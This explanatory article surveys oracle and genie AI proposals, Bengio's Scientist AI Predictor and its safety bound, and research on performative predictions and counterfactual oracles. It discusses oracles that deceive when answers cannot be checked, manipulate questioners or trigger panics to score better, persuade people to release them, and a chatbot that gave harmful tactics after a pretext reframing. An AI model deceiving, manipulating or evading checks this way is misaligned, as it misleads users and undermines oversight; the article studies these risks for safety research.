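# Oracle and genie AI: why their answers are hard to trust, and the proposal to ask for narrow programs instead

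## What oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools are

In research on advanced AI, an oracle is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. A genie carries out a limited order and then waits for another. Researchers proposed both as ways to use a machine more capable than its makers without letting it pursue its own plans. Both designs are hard to trust because a system that knows more than its users can give them convincing but wrong answers.

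Suppose a hospital wants a drug for a cancer that no existing drug treats. It could ask an oracle which compound would shrink the tumour without poisoning the patient. The oracle would return only text, perhaps ten pages with a molecular structure, a recipe for making the compound and a forecast of side effects. A chemist could read the pages, doubt them and decide not to act on them. The hospital could instead order a genie to make the drug. The genie would buy reagents, run machines and settle many details that nobody at the hospital saw. It would then deliver a vial, stop and wait for another order.

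### From a mailing list to a typology

In *Re: Passive AI*, a 2005 mailing-list post, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested asking an oracle for a cancer drug. He also sketched an instruction the oracle might follow, which was to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using only specified circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages. *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a discussion site for AI risk, credits Bostrom with the name.

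By 2008, people had suggested building oracles so often that sceptics were tired of answering. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) replied to people who thought that an oracle would need no goals. He also objected that people would be directing powers no human could have invented, with no assurance that the oracle weighed the consequences of its answers as they would. He argued that getting a machine to answer questions "the way the programmers meant them" is already a large technical problem, though he did not call an oracle impossible. *Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom at Oxford, was slightly more favourable. According to the LessWrong entry, it cautiously concluded that oracles are probably safer than AIs left free to act.

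Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took a third position. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), he used Google Maps as the model for a safe AI. The program scores possible routes, displays the best one, and leaves the driver free to change the settings or ignore the advice. In the same way, a tool calculates which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed set of data, and then summarises the calculation for the user, whereas an agent would go on to execute the action. Karnofsky distinguished his tool from the oracles discussed at the time, which he took to be either hostile agents in a box or agents with a carefully built wish to be helpful. He argued that a tool has no wishes, so nobody should expect it to deceive.

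Bostrom drew these strands together in the tenth chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts very capable AIs into four types.

| Type | What people supply | What the system does | A modest relative in use today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A question | Returns an answer and does nothing more | Pocket calculator, search engine |
| Genie | A high-level command | Carries it out, then pauses for the next | Industrial robot |
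| Sovereign | An open-ended mandate | Pursues broad, possibly very long-range goals in the world on its own | Automated trading system |
| Tool | Input, as with ordinary software | Processes the input, with no design for pursuing goals | Spreadsheet |

A participant in an online reading group on the book suggested the robot and the trading system as examples. The same participant counted self-driving cars as sovereigns, which seems doubtful, since a car that takes a destination and stops there behaves more like a genie. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, her notes for that group, pointed out that "sovereign" sounds grander than it is, since an AI that did an office job and never took over anything would be one. She suggested that two scales lie behind the scheme: how far a system acts on its own preferences, and how much say people keep in what it does. Tools fit these scales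 badly, because a tool might run unattended for years, reading scientific papers and writing popular science books, without trying to bring about any particular result.

Other writers group the types differently. The entry *Oracle* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, treats oracles as a subtype of genies, which is reasonable enough, since answering a question is one kind of limited task. Arbital calls a genie a task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence). Its entry *Task-directed AGI* recommends giving the first such systems only goals that are bounded in space and time and achievable with bounded effort.

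### Why an oracle looked safer than a genie

Part of Bostrom's case is about containment. Builders can seal off a machine that only emits text, physically and in software, far more tightly than one that needs equipment and materials to do its work. An oracle could print a blueprint for people to inspect and build from themselves, while a genie would do the building for them. Bostrom thought the gain in speed and convenience hardly justified the weaker containment, though Grace noted that competition could change that judgment, because closely supervised systems may be too slow to keep up with autonomous ones.

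An oracle's goal is also easier to state than a genie's. An oracle should give accurate answers, avoid manipulating anyone, and otherwise leave the world alone. A genie has to understand what people mean by an order, which may be more than they say. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter Oxford paper, argues that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to carry their own values, but could all agree that a safe oracle stays confined and answers accurately. This removes the dispute over whose values to build in, but doesn't explain how to make the answers accurate.

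Even a simple goal like answering accurately can give an oracle a reason to influence what people ask. An oracle built to maximise its accuracy over all the questions it will ever receive would score better if people asked easier ones. Bostrom proposed loading a single question before the program starts, having the program shut down once it answers, and resetting the machine for the next question.

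Bostrom also described a check that suits oracles better than genies. People would build several oracles with different code and different information, keep them from communicating, and see an answer only when all of them give it. Because a question can have many wrong answers but only one true one, agreement is some evidence that the answer is true. The check works poorly for genies because many different sequences of actions may do a job equally well, so disagreement would be little evidence of a mistake. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that if all the oracles share the same faulty definition of a good answer, they may agree on the same bad one.

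Bostrom considered a genie's apparent advantage over a sovereign, that its owner can order it to stop, largely an illusion. The order helps only while the genie still heeds new orders, and a genie that had come to treat its current job as its final goal would ignore it. A preview of the outcome before the genie starts might help more, but builders could give a sovereign the same feature. Grace doubted that previews would catch the worst cases, because a short description has to leave out nearly everything about a complicated future, and a genie that misunderstands its user's values will not know which details the user would have objected to.

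On these considerations alone, oracles are the safest, followed by genies and then sovereigns. The shorter Oxford paper accepts that oracles have this advantage but still warns that they are "not particularly safe".

### One type can do the work of another

Bostrom weakened his own ranking by observing that the types can imitate each other. A genie ordered only to answer questions is in effect an oracle. An oracle can give step-by-step instructions for anything a genie would have done, or supply a genie's source code. Even an oracle limited to yes-or-no answers could reveal that code, because someone could ask whether the first bit of a working genie's program is a zero, then ask about the second, and continue to the end. A program a million bits long would take a million questions, which a script could easily ask.

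The types therefore differ in which precautions suit them, but hardly at all in what they could eventually bring about. Michael Wilson, to whom Bostrom was replying in 2005, had already recognized that an oracle asked for a plan of action reshapes the world through the person who asked. Bostrom made the same point in his book. If the plan meets the stated request in a disastrous way that nobody intended, and people follow it, the result is the same as if the machine had acted by itself. An oracle adds a pause in which a person might notice the problem, but how much that pause helps depends on whether the person can understand the plan.

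### Who may ask

Even an oracle or genie that works perfectly gives great power to whoever owns it. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that the right to ask questions would have to be limited, since a terrorist could ask for the best way to destroy the world. In the book he added that the owner might be corrupt or merely foolish. A sovereign could reduce this risk, because its builders could design it to give no person or group special influence over the outcome and to resist later attempts to change its purpose. Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* describes an autonomous AI as the hardest kind to build well but the one with the least moral hazard. Because of this trade-off, Bostrom declined to say which type is safest overall. He described the genie as a compromise that may share the disadvantages of the oracle and the sovereign.

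Giving everyone access to an oracle does not solve the problem of misuse. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) showed this with a small experiment and a theorem in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. The chatbot Claude Opus 5.5 refused when they asked for ways to make a coworker unhappy, but it listed the tactics when they posed as someone who expected such treatment and wanted to prepare.

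The theorem concerns a game between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The defender chooses a row in a table of payoffs *A* and the attacker chooses a column. Each may mix the choices at random, with probabilities *p* for the rows and *q* for the columns. The best average payoff the defender can guarantee is

*v* = max over *p* of min over *q* of *p*ᵀ*Aq*.

Both players have limited computing power and may be unable to work out their best strategies alone. The AI can, but it cannot tell who is asking, so any advice it gives reaches both sides. If it publishes the defender's best *p*, the attacker can see which rows that strategy uses and work out which columns do best against it. In almost all such games the two sets are the same size, and the attacker's best *q* is then the only solution to a system of linear equations. Complexity theorists expect solving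 that system to be easier than finding a best strategy without advice. So if public advice lets the defender play perfectly in every such game, it also lets an attacker with at least as much computing power play perfectly in every one.

In a second model, the AI provides information instead of computing power. A treasure lies in one of two places. Each player searches one place, and if both find the treasure, they split it. Without advice, each player gets half on average. If only the defender learns the location, the defender's average share rises to three quarters. If both learn it, each gets half. Mattsson and colleagues also found games in which the AI, by revealing only part of what it knows, can help the defender without helping the attacker.

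Their results cover contests between two directly opposed sides, and most questions people ask a chatbot don't involve such a contest. The theorem also doesn't apply to advice given privately to the defender. But then someone has to decide who receives the advice, and that person holds the power that worried Bostrom.

### Reward, misalignment, truth and honesty

Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and part of the training often uses rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. The system produces an answer, and an evaluator, which may be a person, another program or a mechanical test, judges it to determine the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the system to make answers like those that earned a high reward more likely. After many rounds the system tends to produce answers that score well, but not necessarily for the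 reason its developers intended. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, rewarding a machine for safe behaviour is much easier than writing down an exact goal that would produce it, but checking what the machine has learned is much harder.

A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its makers or users intend. The oracle that steers people towards easy questions is an example, even if it means no harm.

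"Truthful" and "honest" also mean different things. A truthful answer is correct, while an honest answer reports the system's own best estimate. Suppose the oracle's best estimate is that the cancer drug will fail, but the drug works. Predicting failure would have been honest but untrue, and predicting success would have been true but dishonest. A clinical trial can test whether the answer is true, but testing whether it is honest requires finding out the system's best estimate, which the printed answer may not reveal.

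### Safe to run, and fit to believe

Today's AI systems fit these categories loosely. A chatbot answering a question resembles an oracle. An AI agent repairing a piece of software resembles a genie, because it carries out an order, reports back and waits. The same model often fills both roles, and some chatbots search the web or run code to answer a question. When an agent reports that it has finished a job, someone has to decide whether to believe the report, as they would with an oracle's answer.

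Debate about oracles often conflates whether a system is safe to run with whether people should believe its answers. Even if nobody could misuse an oracle and it never tried to escape, its ten pages on the cancer drug could still be wrong, and a chemist who knows less than the oracle might not find the mistake. Conversely, Bostrom observed that an oracle nobody trusts could still be useful for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A mathematical proof is the standard example, because a simple mechanical procedure can confirm each step, whatever the oracle's goals.

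Where checking is possible but takes a lot of work, he proposed checking a random sample. If a thousand randomly chosen answers all turn out to be correct, we can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate among the rest is below about 0.3 per cent. This applies only to the kind of question sampled. Some answers are impossible for anyone to check, and a good record on the others is weak evidence that these are correct, since a deceptive oracle could answer correctly whenever it expected that people could verify the result.

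## Whether a machine that only answers questions has goals

An oracle would need a reason to answer correctly when people can check and mislead them when they can't. People who propose oracles often reply that a machine built only to answer questions has no goals, and so no reason to mislead. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a goal. Deception could come from a goal about the world, which a system has if it selects its outputs for the effects they will have. A system that selects outputs only for how well they fit the question and the evidence is still searching for something, but it isn't trying to influence what happens after it answers.

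### Yudkowsky's argument from search

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argued that an oracle must have goals. Of all the ways to fill a computer's memory, only a tiny fraction contain a good answer to a hard question. A machine that reliably produces such answers must therefore be a powerful optimisation process, with power measured by how small a target the process can hit. He concluded that the goal of answering questions gives rise to the subgoals of choosing efficient ways to solve problems, gathering information, extracting what matters from it and, on his assumptions, rewriting the machine's own code until it is capable enough. Even if it only "wants to answer questions", a process that powerful is frightening to be near unless it shares its users' values.

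Yudkowsky also explained why people overlook this. Someone who says "7:30" when asked the time doesn't notice pursuing any goal, but giving that answer required a brain, a watch bought with money, and the skill of turning one's head, learned in infancy. People imagine an oracle based on their own experience of answering questions, so they leave out everything that makes an answer possible.

Hitting a small target doesn't by itself show that an oracle has goals about the world. A pocket calculator that multiplies two ten-digit numbers picks the right result out of roughly 10²⁰ possible strings of digits, and it has no goals. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the calculator's designers found the method in advance, whereas a general oracle has to find methods for itself. But choosing how to think doesn't require a goal about the world either. A chess program chooses which lines of play to examine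 further based on the position on the board. It needs a standard for telling promising calculations from useless ones, but that standard can refer to the problem alone.

Whether gathering information requires a goal about the world depends on how the machine gets its data. A machine that learns from a fixed collection of records only has to fit them, but one that may run experiments, contact people or rent more computers has to choose among actions with effects outside itself, so something in it must rank those effects. Here Yudkowsky's argument does lead to a goal about the world, though possibly a modest one. Self-improvement may or may not involve such a goal, depending on how the system judges changes to its code. It might keep a change because the new version predicts old records better, or because the new version will answer more questions correctly over the coming year. The second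 rule rewards influence over which questions people ask. Yudkowsky's extreme example was a universe filled with tiny users asking tiny, easy questions.

The argument therefore shows that a capable oracle must search hard. It does not show that the oracle needs goals about the world, unless the oracle also acts to get information or its makers score it on what happens after it answers.

Some people propose giving the machine the goal of having no effects except through its answers. Yudkowsky replied that no physical computer could meet this goal. A spinning hard drive shifts objects outside the room by about the width of a neutron, and chaotic physics can amplify that shift into a large one. If the designers attach an infinite penalty to any effect, every option scores equally badly, and the goal gives the machine no guidance. This is a good objection to forbidding effects, but not to a design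 in which effects play no part in the choice of answer. For example, a calculator warms the desk it sits on, but that warming plays no part in which digits it displays.

Yudkowsky's comparison with natural selection is harder to dismiss. Selection favoured only the copying of DNA, yet it produced humans, who have drives of their own and have altered much of the Earth's land. An oracle might similarly acquire goals from the process that built it, even if answering questions doesn't require them.

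### The dispute over tool AI

In 2012, Karnofsky proposed tools modelled on Google Maps, which would still search for answers but would not act on them. According to Steve Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, Yudkowsky replied the same year that nobody knows how to make and operate a generally intelligent oracle safely, any more than other kinds of general AI. This objection is compatible with Karnofsky's distinction between calculating and acting, but it implies that removing the action does not remove the difficult part.

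In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that part of the difficulty comes from the search itself. Google Maps searches only routes, so its worst output is a bad route. A tool that searches over plans of any kind can return one that scores well for reasons its users never considered. Suppose a hospital asks for the plan that most reduces its recorded infections. Testing fewer patients would lower the count, and so would turning away the sickest. A weak search might miss these plans, but a strong one will find them, along with others whose faults are harder to see. The tool can be dangerous without any wish to harm patients. Bostrom also suspected that a strong enough search is much the same as a goal. That seems right for a search that can take actions to improve its own results, such as acquiring more hardware, but doubtful for one that only ranks entries on a list.

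Even if someone could build a safe oracle, competitors might prefer something faster. Byrnes attributes this objection to a 2016 essay by Gwern, who argued that an AI allowed to act does more than one that only advises, so there will always be money in building it. Byrnes thought this reasoning was backwards. He argued that a more powerful and less safe alternative to any safe design will tempt somebody, so society has to agree to stop at some point. He considered oracles a good place to stop because they could supply most of the benefits, including advice on building better oracles or a safe agent.

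He also thought such an agreement would be easier to enforce for oracles than for agents. An auditor can at least hope to verify that a machine only puts pixels on a screen. A rule that agents must have a "low impact" would be harder to enforce because people can keep disagreeing about how low is low enough. A rogue employee could also make a cautious agent reckless by deleting the code that makes it ask permission, while converting an oracle into an agent would probably take more work.

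Byrnes assumed that someone had already built an oracle that gives honest answers and doesn't manipulate people, so he addressed whether the research is worthwhile and left open whether it can succeed. A commenter objected that companies would upgrade their systems step by step and insist at each step that they had not crossed the line. Byrnes added a note in 2022 saying that the post has errors and doesn't reflect his current thinking. The prediction about incentives has held up well, since the leading companies now put much of their effort into agents.

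### How current training can produce goals

Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that predicts events without preferring any of them. He wanted a new approach because current methods may give a model goals nobody chose. His September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes two ways this happens. Models first learn to imitate text written by people who were pursuing goals, and they pick up those goals in the process. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the models to reason better, act with software tools and win the approval of human raters. After training ends, the models still behave as if they were going to be rewarded.

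Bengio said that words like "seek" describe behaviour and don't imply consciousness. In this sense, a chatbot that only answers questions can still have goals about the world, because its training favoured answers that had certain effects on the people rating them. Yudkowsky's analogy with natural selection fits this case better than his argument from search does.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). They propose increasing intelligence while limiting the other two, whereas an ordinary oracle limits only affordances.

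### How the Scientist AI Predictor works

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design centred on a neural network called the Predictor, which receives a question and returns a probability. The paper sets out what the Predictor must do and how its makers would have to train it.

Before training, software converts every source into statements that are definitely true or false. "Hello!" is neither, but "Yoshua said 'Hello!'" is true if he said it. The dataset records measurements, proofs and the outputs of computations as facts, and almost everything else as a claim that a particular source made at a particular time. If the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the dataset records that the website stated this, but not whether it is true.

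The open question then becomes a variable to estimate. Whenever the data contain "someone claimed X", the system must consider "X is true" as one possible explanation of the claim, and assign it a probability. The target for that probability is the Bayesian posterior

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ),

where *y* is the statement in question, *x* is the context supplied with it, *D*ₙ is the dataset of *n* records and *P*₀ is the prior, a starting distribution over possible explanations of the world that favours simpler ones.

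An invented example shows what the conversion achieves. Suppose one in ten drugs of a certain kind works. A company's press releases claim success 90 per cent of the time when a drug works and 50 per cent of the time when it doesn't. After one release claiming success, the probability that the drug works is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17.

A system that had learned to imitate the company would instead predict what the next release will claim. If each release depends only on whether the drug works, the next one has about a 57 per cent chance of claiming success. Now suppose an independent hospital reports success, and that such hospitals do so for 80 per cent of working drugs and 5 per cent of useless ones. The probability that the drug works rises to about 76 per cent. If the software had recorded the first press release as a fact, it would have put that probability at 100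 per cent from the start.

A second trained component, the Explainer, lists human-readable statements that might be relevant to a question, as a scientist might list possible causes. The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, and the system can average over several such lists to reach an answer. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might sketch a proof, which could justify more confidence than the network's first guess.

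This works only if "X is true" comes to mean the same thing in the network as it does to a reader. Bengio and colleagues expect that it will, because a single fact can explain many claims, measurements and contradictions at once, in several languages, which makes it the most compact thing to represent. They list this as an assumption that needs testing. The assumption seems safest where there are many measurements. On a subject that people discuss a lot but measure little, "most people believe X" might explain the records just as compactly as "X is true".

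An honest answer from the Predictor can also be wrong, because its data may be thin or its prior poor. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same programme, Bengio (2025) claimed that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie.

### Training without regard to consequences

Nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers, and this rule is what most separates the design from a chatbot. The rule also covers the choice between finished versions. A company that trained three Predictors correctly but kept the one its customers liked best would break it.

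The Predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. The design models these answers as outside interventions on the world. People may later add the observed results of an answer to the dataset for a future Predictor, as one more record to explain. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan spread over many answers.

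Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. Suppose a fair coin lands after the Predictor goes into use, and swap heads and tails throughout every possible future, leaving the past unchanged. To pass the test, an objective must give the same score to a Predictor and its swapped counterpart, so an objective that rewarded heads would fail. The test cannot detect a preference for an outcome that looks the same after every available swap, and Bengio and colleagues don't work out how many useful swaps a real system would have. They also don't fully establish how the mathematical form relates to the plain rule.

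This answers much of Yudkowsky's 2008 argument. The search may still be very powerful, but training directs it towards explaining a fixed set of records. Gathering information did require choices about the world, and that step now moves to the scaffold, the paper's term for the ordinary code around the Predictor. People write and audit the scaffold's criteria, so they can see any goals it has.

One function of the scaffold is to act as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system gives the answer and if it gives none. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if releasing it raises the log-odds by at least a set threshold. For example, if the estimates are 1 per cent with the answer and 0.5 per cent without it, the log-odds rise by about 0.7, so a guardrail with a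 threshold of 0.5 would block the answer.

The same arrangement could supervise an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an agent proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor forecasts the consequences, and independent controls back up the Predictor's judgment. The whole system would be an agent even though the Predictor isn't one, so the system would be closer to a supervised genie than to an oracle.

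### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Training never reaches the ideal posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a limit its designers have chosen, compared with a system that never answers. To bound this probability, they sort all possible Predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers depart from the posterior.

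- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction, in any band and at any step.

The theorem is that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

In each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad times the fraction before training, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average of these fractions, weighted by how often training lands in each band, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

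Suppose, for illustration, that at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous in any band before training, and that training multiplies that fraction by no more than 100. The probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is then at most 100 × 0.000001, or one in ten thousand. If training could multiply the fraction by a million, the bound would be 1, which every probability satisfies, so the theorem would not be reassuring.

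The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, but the case for safety requires the product to be small, and some of the premises behind that claim are weaker than others.

| Premise or result | Status in the paper |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior passes the swap test | Proved |
| The bound holds, given a finite C_bad | Proved |
| C_bad is small | Argued |
| R_shell is small | Argued |
| The Predictor approaches the posterior with enough computing power | Assumed |
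| "X is true" acquires its ordinary meaning | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| The guardrail would keep total risk within the limit if the Predictor were ideal | Assumed, to be checked for each use |

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms its users. To let this happen, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 turns for each of 100 users, or 10,000 turns in all. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

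They offer this only to convey scale, and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence matters a great deal because errors in a neural network often have a common source. If a single flaw led a Predictor to underestimate every slow psychological harm, it would make all 10,000 mistakes, and the relevant fraction would be the share of Predictors with that flaw, which might be 1 per cent. In the paper's appendix, they acknowledge a version of this problem. Their argument relies on harmful errors being rare, but such errors can be much more common if they lie along directions in which Predictors vary easily without much change in their loss.

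The case for a small C_bad is that training has no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. This is a good reason to expect less danger than from a system rewarded for its effects. It doesn't rule out accidents, since whatever lowers the loss fastest might coincide with underestimating some harm. Nobody can compute either quantity in practice. Researchers could look for dangerous Predictors within a narrow band. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though the claim could still be false if they found none.

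Readers who doubt the argument about C_bad can rely instead on a simpler result in the appendix. If the Predictor gets close enough to the ideal posterior, and the guardrail would be adequate with that posterior, the finished system is safe by the same standard. Unlike the main theorem, this result doesn't cover the period before training gets that close.

### Limits of the safety case

The bound covers harm arising from the Predictor's own misalignment. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse by people and mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The theorem measures danger by the posterior, so if the records contain no sign of some hazard, a Predictor could meet every condition and still contribute to a disaster. Bengio and colleagues also leave for later the safety of agents built around the Predictor and the behaviour of several interacting Predictors.

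Small risks can also accumulate. Suppose each of 100 released answers raises the log-odds of a harm by 0.05, well under a guardrail threshold of 0.5. If the increases add up, the total is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148, so odds of one in 10,000 would become about one in 67. The paper therefore requires a separate check on the whole series of answers, and suggests that designers might divide a fixed budget of risk among them.

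Somebody also has to define the harm the guardrail should prevent. The paper concedes that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but argues that the definition can be imperfect here, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and training never pushes the Predictor to find loopholes in it. An agent whose proposals the guardrail screens might still find those loopholes.

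The design also does not guarantee that the Predictor's statements reveal everything it has learned. The network may represent things that cannot be put into words, and a hidden process in it could in principle produce sensible explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a process must either be detectable in the explanations or produce the kind of coordinated error they expect to be rare. Their expectation that such errors are rare again depends on R_shell and C_bad.

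### No published test by late 2026

The 2026 paper specifies requirements for converting sources into claims and facts, but it gives no finished algorithm for this and reports no trained Predictor. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia donated computing resources to the project that LawZero (2026) described as essential to training and evaluating its core components at scale. The November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* in Be Giant reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

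In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed theoretical work and an experiment on existing language models, which could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. It listed no results from a trained Predictor, and none appear to have been published elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues suggest an intermediate experiment in which researchers would train an ordinary language model further on the converted data with the new objective, then compare its safety and accuracy with those of other models. Even a good result would be indirect evidence, because their design rules out starting from a pretrained language model.

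## Predictions that change what they predict

An oracle rewarded only for accuracy can still have a reason to influence events, because people act on forecasts and their actions can change the outcome. If a newspaper forecasts a run on a bank, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and so cause one. Researchers call a forecast that affects its own outcome a performative prediction. An oracle whose forecasts have this effect can sometimes score better by bringing about a predictable outcome than by describing an uncertain one.

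Economists worked on this problem long before anyone proposed oracle AI. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that Grunberg and Modigliani asked in 1954 when a public prediction can still come true even though it changes the course of events. Suppose someone publishes a forecast *q* of the probability of a bank run, and the probability then becomes *R*(*q*). The forecast is self-consistent if *R*(*q*) = *q*, which means that it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. If small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the probability of a run, at least one self-consistent forecast always exists. Herbert Simon's argument for this is geometric. The graph of *R*(*q*) is an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must touch the rising diagonal, where *R*(*q*) = *q*.

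Abrupt reactions to forecasts can make a self-consistent forecast impossible. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that orders social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a Covid-19 wave exceeds one half. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without distancing the wave always comes, so every forecast is wrong. With a bank run, by contrast, several forecasts may be self-consistent, and an oracle could choose among them.

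### How an accuracy score can reward a panic

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is clear. The rule is proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe, assuming that the report does not affect the event. One proper rule is minus the squared error,

*S*(*q*, *y*) = −(*q* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the run happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is *p*, the expected squared error is

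*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The term (*q* − *p*)² measures how far the forecast is from the true probability, and an honest, well-informed forecaster can reduce it to zero. The term *p*(1 − *p*) measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest when *p* is one half and shrinks as *p* approaches 0 or 1. Ordinary forecasters cannot change this term, but a performative forecast can reduce it by changing *p*.

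Suppose a bank run is 5 per cent likely if an oracle publishes a calm forecast and 99 per cent likely if it publishes an alarming one. Forecasts of 5 per cent and 99 per cent would then both be accurate. The expected squared error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the calm forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the alarming one. An oracle that minimised expected error would publish the alarming forecast and cause a panic, even though it had no goal concerning the bank and its forecast was accurate.

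The best-scoring forecast can also be inaccurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank for which

*R*(*q*) = *q* − 1.5(*q* − 0.1)(*q* − 0.6)(*q* − 0.9),

so the self-consistent forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Under squared error, the best forecast is none of these. Announcing 100 per cent leads to a run with probability 94.6 per cent and gives an expected error of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for announcing either 10 or 90 per cent. The oracle would cause a panic and overstate it as well.

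Oesterheld and colleagues proved that changing the scoring rule does not generally solve the problem. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probabilities it produces. In 948 random simulations with five possible outcomes, the distance between the two averaged 0.10. For yes-or-no questions, they found rules that make the inaccuracy as small as desired if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. But under those rules, accuracy might affect the score a great deal for probabilities near two thirds and hardly at all near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the inaccuracy arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but in a model that also includes audits.

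These results assume an oracle that accounts for its own influence, but a system trained only to match old records gets no reward for influencing anything. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways the problem could still arise. The system might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might keep whichever versions scored best after release. Or a system trained on history might start using its influence once it had some. The first is the kind of search that worried Yudkowsky, and the second is why Scientist AI's designers forbid choosing between finished Predictors by their results.

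*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) extends the worry from banks to the whole world. A predictor that chose among self-consistent forecasts might favour highly stable worlds because they are easiest to predict. People would refuse to carry out a plan forecast to end in catastrophe, but that would only push the predictor towards predictable futures that look good to its readers. Some bad forecasts would come true even if everyone disliked them. For example, a depositor who expects a bank run does best to withdraw early, even if all the depositors would prefer the bank to survive.

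One remedy is to change how the oracle learns. Oesterheld and colleagues consider training that holds the outcome probabilities fixed while it improves the forecast, then updates those probabilities and repeats. In their bank example, if the oracle first forecasts a 50 per cent chance of a run, the actual chance becomes 47.6 per cent. That figure becomes the next forecast, and the forecasts eventually settle at 10 per cent. If the first forecast is 70 per cent, the next is 71.8 per cent, and the forecasts eventually settle at 90 per cent. In both cases the final forecast is accurate and nothing in training favours a panic, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

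### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed separating the answers people read from the answers that earn a reward. They made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it.

Their counterfactual oracle first writes its answer. A random draw then determines what happens next. Usually the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read the answer. Occasionally the draw produces an "erasure", in which nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system instead waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and gives the reward. The formula is

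*R* = *I*_E × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, *S* is a proper scoring rule, and *I*_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise.

The oracle gets zero reward whenever someone reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. It maximises its reward by giving the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads the answer. If the bank's risk without a forecast is 5 per cent, the oracle should answer 5 per cent, since causing a panic can't improve its score.

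Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies with a small neural network that learned only from erasures. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If investors and customers saw it, a company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. During training, the network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones.

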